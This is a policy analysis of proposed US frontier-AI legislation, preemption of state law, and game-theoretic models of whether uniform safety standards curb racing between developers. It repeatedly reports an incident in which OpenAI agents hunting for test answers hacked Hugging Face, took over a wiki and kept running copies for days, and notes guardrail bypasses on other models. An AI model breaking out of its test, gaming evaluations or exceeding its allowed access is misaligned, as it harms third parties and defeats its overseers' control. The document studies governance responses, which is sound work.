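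MONITOR would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would again do the testing. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

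Under a licensing law, a developer would also have to wait for a late evaluation to finish, so an understaffed regulator could delay a safe and useful model for months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a different approach, a federal blueprint from OpenAI under which the government would test models before release but couldn't block their release. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

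The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

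Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after being signed into law, but the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. For example, if the president signed it on 1 March 2027, most of its requirements would begin in September 2028.

In the table, "July" marks details from the first version of FRONTIER, which Trahan may have changed.

| Point | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI Act |
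|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | July: developers that spend heavily on AI research and development | Developers of advanced models; exact threshold unconfirmed | Frontier developers; exact threshold unconfirmed |
| What they must report, and when | July: critical safety incidents, through a confidential channel; deadline unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Incidents; trigger and deadline unconfirmed |
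| Whether harm is needed | Probably not, if the bill keeps the definition in an earlier draft | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Power to block or withdraw a model | Yes; July: emergency orders can also restrict internal use | Yes; no release without approval | Yes; the Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt |
| Liability | July: verification organisations get broad immunity | Unconfirmed | Developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties |
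| Binding safety requirements | No federal standards | Approval before release | Standards set by the government |
| Effect on state law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

MONITOR could amount to a minimum standard if the regulator applied the same conditions to every applicant. FRONTIER mostly creates a process for checking standards that companies write themselves.

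Even a law with binding standards can leave the reporting duty incomplete. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that CIRCIA, the cyber-incident law, still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. Congress could avoid a similar delay by specifying in the AI statute what triggers a report and when it is due. The July version of FRONTIER sets one date, giving the regulator 180 days after enactment to open its confidential reporting channel, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

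### The Hugging Face breach as a test

Suppose one of these proposals had been fully in force when OpenAI's agents, running mostly on an unreleased research model, broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone.

FRONTIER might have required OpenAI to report its loss of control over its agents. Under the June draft from which the bill was developed, an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm. If Trahan kept that definition, the loss of control would probably qualify, provided that the reporting duty covers unreleased models.

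An order to stop is less likely. The July version of the bill allowed emergency orders only for imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The government would have struggled to show that agents looking for test answers posed such a risk. If it succeeded, it could suspend or restrict the model, including inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Suspending the model would not repair the systems it had damaged.

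Under the July version, a developer could contest an order by requesting an expedited hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order, for example by keeping a suspended model running, could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

MONITOR would have given the government little control over the research model, because OpenAI had no reason to seek approval to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale and would have needed approval. A regulator could have asked for better containment of OpenAI's tests as a condition of approving Sol, if the law allowed such conditions. Whether OpenAI would have had to report the breach is unconfirmed.

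The SAFE AI Act fits the case best because its evaluators would already have been inside OpenAI and might have learned of the July events without waiting for a report. The draft covers models before internal deployment, although OpenAI could argue that a hacking test comes earlier than deployment.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists incident reporting among the bill's requirements. In the announcement, Jacobs complains of models that break out of tests and hack other companies, so the sponsors presumably want such incidents reported. The sponsors still need wording that covers a hack that injures no one.

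Jacobs describes the emergency power as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The intrusion was over by the time OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. But OpenAI took nine more days to find the last version from the research model's family that was still running. Government evaluators enforcing an order that covered every copy might have found it sooner.

The liability rule could also let Hugging Face claim compensation for the cost of investigating the breach and restoring its systems. Compensation would not require a developer to make repairs, but the prospect of paying it might persuade the developer to help its victim quickly.

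In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was seeking to fix FRONTIER's weakness on containment by adding language on containing models, and he wanted a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A separate House bill, unveiled two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

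### The Great American AI Act draft

FRONTIER grew out of a much larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft was 269 pages long and also covered workforce policy, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

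The draft had a broader reporting trigger than the state laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft did not require a critical safety incident to cause harm, or the deaths or damage in a catastrophe to come from a single incident. But the draft left out a model's deception of its developer and, unlike the state laws, exempted frontier developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

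According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a developer would have had to report any potential hazard that a verification organisation found. This could have alerted the government to some near misses. The penalty would have been $1 million per violation, the same as California's maximum.

In return for these federal duties, the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some in the industry disliked the audits and data-sharing. LawAI argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption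 and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The sponsors never introduced the draft.

### President Trump's voluntary framework

The White House has relied on agreements with developers. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. It expressly ruled out mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

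By early October, the companies had made nonbinding promises of more oversight and independent audits. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. The task force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

A company that misses the December deadline breaks no statute, and the commitments don't give the government power to order a repair. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the developer would decide whether to follow the task force's call for immediate disclosure. The framework's advantage is speed, since developers may have auditors at work before the new Congress has held a hearing on any of the bills.

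Hashim and colleagues think the administration has gone further than its executive order implies. They write that MONITOR's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, a developer may already need the government's consent in practice, even though no statute sets out what test its model must pass or how to appeal.

### The export-control order on Claude Fable 5

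The administration has also used older law against one developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, including Claude Fable 5. Mills reports that the department acted after researchers found that people could bypass the models' safety guardrails.

The department used an "is-informed letter", which lets it require a named company to get a licence for a particular item without first writing a rule for the whole industry. Mills describes the letter as the first direct use of US export controls on model weights. An earlier rule, published in January 2025, would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply.

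Export law lets the government act quickly and press a developer to make repairs. The department can refuse a licence until the developer fixes the guardrails, or grant one on condition that it does. But these controls cover transfers abroad and, for some technology, access by foreign nationals inside the United States. They don't set a general safety standard for a model that an American company sells to American customers, or require the company to report a break-in at another American company.

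The letter also applied to only one developer. A competitor whose model had equally weak guardrails would have had no obligations until it received its own letter. Courts also have limited power to review export-control decisions, whereas the July version of FRONTIER gave developers a hearing and an appeal.

That version of FRONTIER would have made its emergency orders the only way the federal government could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would have protected companies from improvised orders. It might also have prevented the government from restricting a model through export law, unless the Commerce Department could show that it had a different reason, such as keeping the technology from a foreign military.

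### One national rule or a federal floor

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law, and Congress can decide how far it goes. The June draft would have blocked state rules on model development generally. The July version of FRONTIER narrowed this to rules on transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, notes that states could still have regulated how companies deploy AI. None of the three pending proposals would displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable political shift.

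One argument for a national rule is that separate state rules can make a developer prepare several reports on one incident, even though a model is usually the same product in every state. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the July bill, said it offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A federal regulator could also compare incidents nationwide and see classified information about threats, which most state offices cannot do.

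Supporters of a single federal standard can point to state enforcement as a safeguard if a federal agency neglects its job. According to the *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, state attorneys general could have received companies' confidential audit material and shared enforcement with the US Attorney General under the June draft. This would have protected the public if federal officials failed to enforce the standard, but not if the standard itself was weak, because states could enforce only the duties it contained.

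The FAQ cites the Clean Air Act as a model of shared enforcement. But the Act also supports the case against a single standard, because it generally lets states set stricter pollution limits for factories. It also lets California seek permission for stricter rules on new cars, which other states may then copy.

Advocates of a federal floor want Congress to set minimum duties and let states add to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked the Senate in a September letter for binding, government-written safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, also wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards.

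The Hugging Face breach supports their position because it exposed a gap in SB 53 that California legislators are already trying to close. If Congress had passed the July version of FRONTIER, California probably could not have added a duty to report such a breach, because that version barred states from imposing new obligations in this area. A three-year ban like the one in the June draft, if enacted in January 2027, would have lasted until January 2030.

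The SAFE AI Act's sponsors avoid a gap in reporting duties by leaving state laws in place. If the Act displaced those laws on the day it passed, companies could go 18 months without either a state reporting duty or a working federal one.

Congress could set a minimum standard that lets states make more kinds of incident reportable, while allowing one federal report to satisfy every state's filing requirement, much as SB 53 already accepts an approved federal standard. If a state rule made it impossible to obey federal law, the federal rule would prevail anyway.

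The argument for pre-emption is therefore stronger for paperwork than for safety requirements. It is weakest for a bill like FRONTIER, which sets no binding federal standards, because states would give up their power to set rules and get mainly a system of audits in return.

### The prospects

None of the three proposals is likely to become law before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will control Congress, which should help all three, but they will still need Republican support because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. They will also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

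Some version of FRONTIER probably has the best chance of passing, because it would require the least of companies and Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles AI bills. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version as pending in that committee. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. He has long supported pre-emption, and restoring it to win his support could lose Democratic votes. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July version gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

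Schiff's MONITOR bill has no Republican backing, and the Senate will have only a few weeks to consider it before he has to reintroduce it. A full licensing system would also require Congress to openly adopt what Trump's executive order ruled out.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, but it is still a draft. Beyer says its sponsors are consulting experts and working with the relevant committees before they introduce a final text. Opponents have more to object to in its government evaluators, liability rule and limits on the growth of capabilities than in FRONTIER's audits, so it is unlikely to pass unchanged.

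Other proposals may influence the outcome. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked the same month. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

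Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators considered a draft in September that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws. The proposal could return in the new Congress.

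## Whether a uniform minimum standard would change how developers compete

Safety work takes money and time, so a developer that pays for it alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. Disclosure can also put a developer at a disadvantage, because a company that reports its incidents while its competitors keep quiet may look like the most dangerous. Supporters of a uniform minimum standard hope to remove both disadvantages. If the law holds every major developer to the same requirements, no company falls behind by meeting them, and customers can compare incident records compiled under the same rules.

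This argument assumes that competition makes developers cut safety work, and that regulators would catch enough violations to change their behaviour.

### How a race can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of the problem. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

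The result depends on three other quantities:

- *n*, the number of teams.
- *μ*, the highest capability a team can have. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *e*, the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival, instead of watching it succeed, is worth *s* × *e*. But lowering safety also adds *ε*/*n* to the chance of disaster, through the races the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, they choose full safety.

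With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity is half the maximum, both choose full safety.

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper show why a minimum standard could help, although the paper doesn't test one. In the example with two hostile teams, both cut safety equally, so neither gains an advantage, but a team that moved to full safety alone would win only one race in eight. If a rule raised both to full safety, each would still win half the time, the risk of disaster would disappear and each team's expected payoff would double.

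Less intuitively, the model also predicts that disaster becomes more likely when teams know how capable they are. In the same example, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A public report that an AI system broke into another company also reveals to competitors how good the system is at hacking, which is an argument for sending technical details to a regulator in confidence.

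*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a later model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities instead make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results are compatible, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no agreement to check, whereas firms that agree to slow down need to know whether the other is cheating. A regulator that can see every developer's capabilities, without showing them to competitors, could enforce a rule without encouraging a race.

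The effect of a uniform standard may also depend on timing. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers that can save money and move faster by ignoring safety, at the risk of a setback. In the model, those that ignore safety win when the race is short. But private and public interests conflict only under some combinations of risk and timing, so a rule that applies under all of them may not have the intended effect.

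Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the same pressure as a collective action problem, in which all companies would do better if all took care but each has a reason not to. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company trusts the others to cooperate.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
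- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that exploits the others' care doesn't gain much.
- Everyone does badly if nobody cooperates.

If companies expect regulators to enforce a law, they can trust each other more, and a penalty reduces what a careless company gains. Askell and colleagues leave open how much responsibility governments and courts should have for solving the problem, particularly when the companies are in different countries.

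### A worked example with two firms

A simple game shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose two firms split a market worth 100. Safety costs a firm 10. A firm that skips it saves the 10 but can expect accidents to cost it 15. If only one firm skips safety, it releases its product sooner and takes 70 of the market, leaving 30 for its rival.

| | Rival pays for safety | Rival skips safety |
|---|---|---|
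| Firm pays for safety | 50 − 10 = 40 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Firm skips safety | 70 − 15 = 55 | 50 − 15 = 35 |

A firm earns 15 more by not paying for safety, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore skip it and earn 35 each, although they would earn 40 each if both paid. Neither can fix this alone, because its earnings would fall from 35 to 20 if it started paying and its rival did not.

A binding standard changes the outcome only if the expected penalty for skipping safety is more than 15. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator discovers the violation, so a fine of 20 works only if that chance is above 75%. At 50%, the expected penalty is 10 and both firms still skip safety. At 80%, it is 16 and both comply.

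Reporting duties could therefore determine whether a safety standard has any effect. A regulator rarely sees a skipped precaution, but an incident report can lead investigators to one. Audits and whistleblower protection also raise the chance of discovery. Legislators could instead raise the fine to 40, and the regulator would then need to catch only about three violations in eight. But a much larger fine would do more damage when the regulator made a mistake.

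Other consequences can deter developers at a lower chance of detection than a fine requires. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) assumes that if a developer is found to have ignored safety, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing from the market. If that happened to the only developer skipping safety in the worked example, skipping would no longer be worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed about 21%. A regulator that can take products off the market may therefore deter violations even if it seldom detects them.

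Liability can also help. If injured people could recover enough to raise the expected accident costs of a firm that skips safety spending from 15 to more than 30, both firms would pay for safety without a fine. Victims must know what happened to them and win in court to recover anything, so liability also depends on disclosure.

### How actual fines compare

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of revenue, or about 26 minutes of sales. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $600 million, or about 11 days of sales.

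After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though the share varies widely. On that estimate, a developer that spent $1 billion a year on computing for the monitored activity would save about $200 million a year by switching the monitoring off.

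If a rule required monitoring, the EU's maximum fine would outweigh the saving from switching it off as long as the chance of discovery was more than one in three. California's fine would not outweigh the saving even if discovery were certain, unless a court counted more than 200 violations. A company might keep the monitors on anyway to avoid accidents, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but California's fine would add very little to those reasons.

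Even the EU fine would be too small to deter a firm from skipping safety in the two-firm example. If each firm's half of the market were worth $20 billion, the gain from skipping safety would be $6 billion, ten times the maximum fine. The example probably exaggerates how many customers one skipped precaution would win. Still, where being first is worth billions, the power to withdraw a model is a much stronger deterrent than the fine. Of the authorities that enforce the AI statutes now in force, only the European Commission clearly has that power.

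### What developers have done under competitive pressure

In February 2026, Anthropic cited the behaviour of competitors when it replaced a safety commitment it had made in 2023. It had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wrote that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

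The new policy makes some of Anthropic's promises depend on its rivals. It commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

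In a close race with careless rivals, neither commitment applies. A uniform standard could create the second situation if regulators gave Anthropic convincing evidence that its rivals complied. It might therefore restore part of the promise Anthropic gave up. These terms come from version 3.0 of the policy, and Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May.

This is some of the best evidence for the argument, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic was explaining why it had relaxed its promise, so it had an interest in blaming competition. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited a political climate hostile to regulation and tests that could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the strongest security measures were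 also beyond any single company and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic introduced an earlier level of safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, mainly to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Competition therefore doesn't prevent all safety spending, and a company can sometimes persuade others to follow it. The pressure to cut back on safeguards will probably grow as they become more expensive.

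OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause that responds to rivals more directly. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
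- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Two developers with this clause could not keep weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, because each must keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. The risk is that a third company without this limit could release a model with weak safeguards, which would let both developers weaken theirs. A minimum standard would limit how much they could weaken them by preventing the third company from releasing such a model.

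### OpenAI's pause and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

OpenAI has also slowed down alone. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and wrote that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". No law required this, so the claim that competition prevents any developer from slowing down alone is too strong.

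But the circumstances were unusual, because OpenAI's own agents had just caused an embarrassing breach. The pause was also short, and the company kept selling its products. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, a Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

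More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies publicly described this competitive pressure in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

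Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

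The statement is good evidence of what some well-informed people believe, but signing it is much easier than delaying a product. According to an early count in Mowshowitz (2026), *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, with the highest share, nearly 10%, at Anthropic. Senior researchers were more likely to sign, and xAI was notably absent. The signatories also asked for a way to slow development later, which is different from a minimum standard that applies now.

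### OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53

In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 the year before, and it supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

A year later, on 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It would also require them to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

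The timing fits the economic argument that a company that has decided to pay for a safeguard gains if its competitors have to pay too. Three days earlier, OpenAI had described its new monitoring and what it cost. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

The proposal was narrow, however. It would have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face but not the takeover of the German wiki, where the agents bypassed no security controls and took nothing confidential. The published wording also required monitoring but left unclear whether developers would have to report what they found. If they did not have to, the state might be no more likely to discover a violation than before.

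Writing in the Guardian, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised companies that ask for rules after resisting them: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails." He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the same companies had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. A company's willingness to accept a particular rule is therefore better evidence that it wants a common standard than its statements that it wants one.

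### The White House Accord and the speed of development

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord covers several of the main competitors at once, as a uniform standard would, but it is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

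Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties. Without them, the gain from skipping safety in the two-firm example stays at 15. Deception law could still give the accord some force, and published audits could embarrass a company that broke it.

Gan's larger objection, which would apply even to a binding safety standard, is that the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, three developers divide their computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The model follows them from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer gains from getting there first but bears only part of the danger it adds by speeding up.

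| Rule | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No common rule | 18 months | 75% |
| Every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5% | Not limited by the rule | 53.6% |
| A common limit on research into greater capability | 69 months | 4.1% |

On these figures, a fivefold increase in safety spending closes less than a third of the gap between an uncontrolled race and a common limit on speed. A limit that only one developer adopts achieves much less than a common one, because that developer's rivals slow down only partially.

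The percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed several other values, and set the strength of competition to produce the assumed speed. A separate version starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe. The reasoning still points to a limit of minimum standards. Requiring every company to test its models and report incidents does little to reduce the reward for finishing first, unless testing also takes time that no company can avoid.

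### Measured evidence

Direct evidence about AI developers is scarce because no binding uniform standard has been in force long enough to study. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) instead tested volunteers and found that they turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which weaker teams take fewer precautions when each team knows only its own capability. The volunteers didn't face a real company's investors or legal risks, so the experiment can't measure how much safety developers would cut. But it suggests that a regulator should watch companies struggling to catch up at least as closely as the leaders.

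*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states between 2002 and 2009, using differences in when they adopted breach-notification laws. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6.1% on average.

So compulsory disclosure can reduce harm even when a statute doesn't specify how companies must protect their systems, but the effect was modest. The estimate also doesn't show whether companies improved their security to avoid sending notices or customers protected themselves after receiving them. The second explanation would apply poorly to AI, because someone who learns that a thief has copied a model's weights can't do much about it.

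### Protection for established companies

A common objection is that a minimum standard would protect the companies that can most easily afford it. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said OpenAI's proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Newer companies would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and review committees, all of which slow development. OpenAI made much the same point in its 2025 letter, writing that large firms could absorb such costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

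Other industries show that the concern is reasonable. Hotz and Xiao (2011) found that stricter US rules for childcare centres reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, but improved quality, especially in richer ones.

How much a rule favours large developers depends on the kind of cost it creates. Monitoring that takes a fixed share of computing power costs a small developer less in total than a large one. A compliance department or an annual audit may cost both almost the same, which burdens the smaller company much more. Legislators can keep most start-ups outside the rule by covering only companies that train the most powerful models. An exemption based on revenue, however, would also exempt a small company that trains a model as dangerous as OpenAI's, which would leave the public exposed to that danger and give the company a reason to compete by skipping safety measures.

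Having fewer competitors may even reduce risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more danger, and in Gan's model, each developer races harder as the number of developers grows. But weaker competition would also mean higher prices and less choice for customers. Reducing the number of competitors would be a poor reason to write unnecessarily expensive rules.

### Foreign and open-weight competitors

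Suppose a third company, which the standard doesn't cover, takes an extra 10 of revenue from every firm that pays for safety. Two firms that pay would now earn 30 each instead of 40, while two that skip it would still earn 35 each. The gain from skipping rises from 15 to 25, so a fine of 20 would not deter skipping even if the regulator caught every violation.

Both firms earn more when the law makes them pay for safety, and so have a reason to support the rule, unless they face the outside competitor. In that case they earn less under the rule and would prefer not to have it. The public might still be better off with the rule, because the example counts only the accident costs that fall on the firms.

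Companies often raise this objection about China. OpenAI argued in 2025 that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if those laws slowed their American competitors. Lehane said in 2026 that open-source models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a developer can lose business to it even if the model's maker has no office in the country.

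A rule can cover foreign companies if, like the EU AI Act, it applies to everyone who sells in a market, wherever they train their models. A company that wants European customers can't avoid the cost of safety by moving abroad, though it could choose to sell only elsewhere. Enforcement is much harder against a model whose weights are public, but a government could apply the standard to the cloud companies and other businesses that offer the model to customers.

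A standard that required a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model would in effect ban open-weight models. That would remove one source of outside competition, but it would also seriously harm researchers and smaller companies that rely on them.

Open publication could also reduce the incentive to race. In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, no one could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, companies release models late and keep much of their research private. An open model that follows a few months behind still takes customers from careful developers, but most of the reward for being first remains.

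### Whether the minimum becomes the maximum

A company that now does more than its competitors might cut back to whatever the law requires. It could tell customers truthfully that it meets the national safety standard, and customers might not pay more for anything better. This risk is greatest if Congress sets a weak standard and stops the states from adding to it.

In the two-firm example, both firms start with no safeguards, so even a modest minimum improves safety. Real developers already have some safeguards, and a minimum below those would mostly affect the company with the weakest ones. That could still help, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both depend partly on what that company does. Companies would also still have some reason to exceed the minimum, since complying with a statute doesn't usually prevent an injured person from arguing that the company was negligent.

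A standard written as a fixed list of controls is easy to check, but developers can follow it long after better methods exist. Anthropic abandoned detailed lists for its future models because it found them too rigid. It now recommends that each developer make a strong argument that its risks are under control, and that an outside body decide whether the argument is good enough. This would let the standard rise as technology improves, but it would make violations harder to prove.

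Uncertain tests weaken enforcement in the same way. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. If a developer with full access can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, a regulator may see a violation and be unable to prove it, which deters developers no more than failing to find it would.

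### Why a stricter standard may encourage concealment

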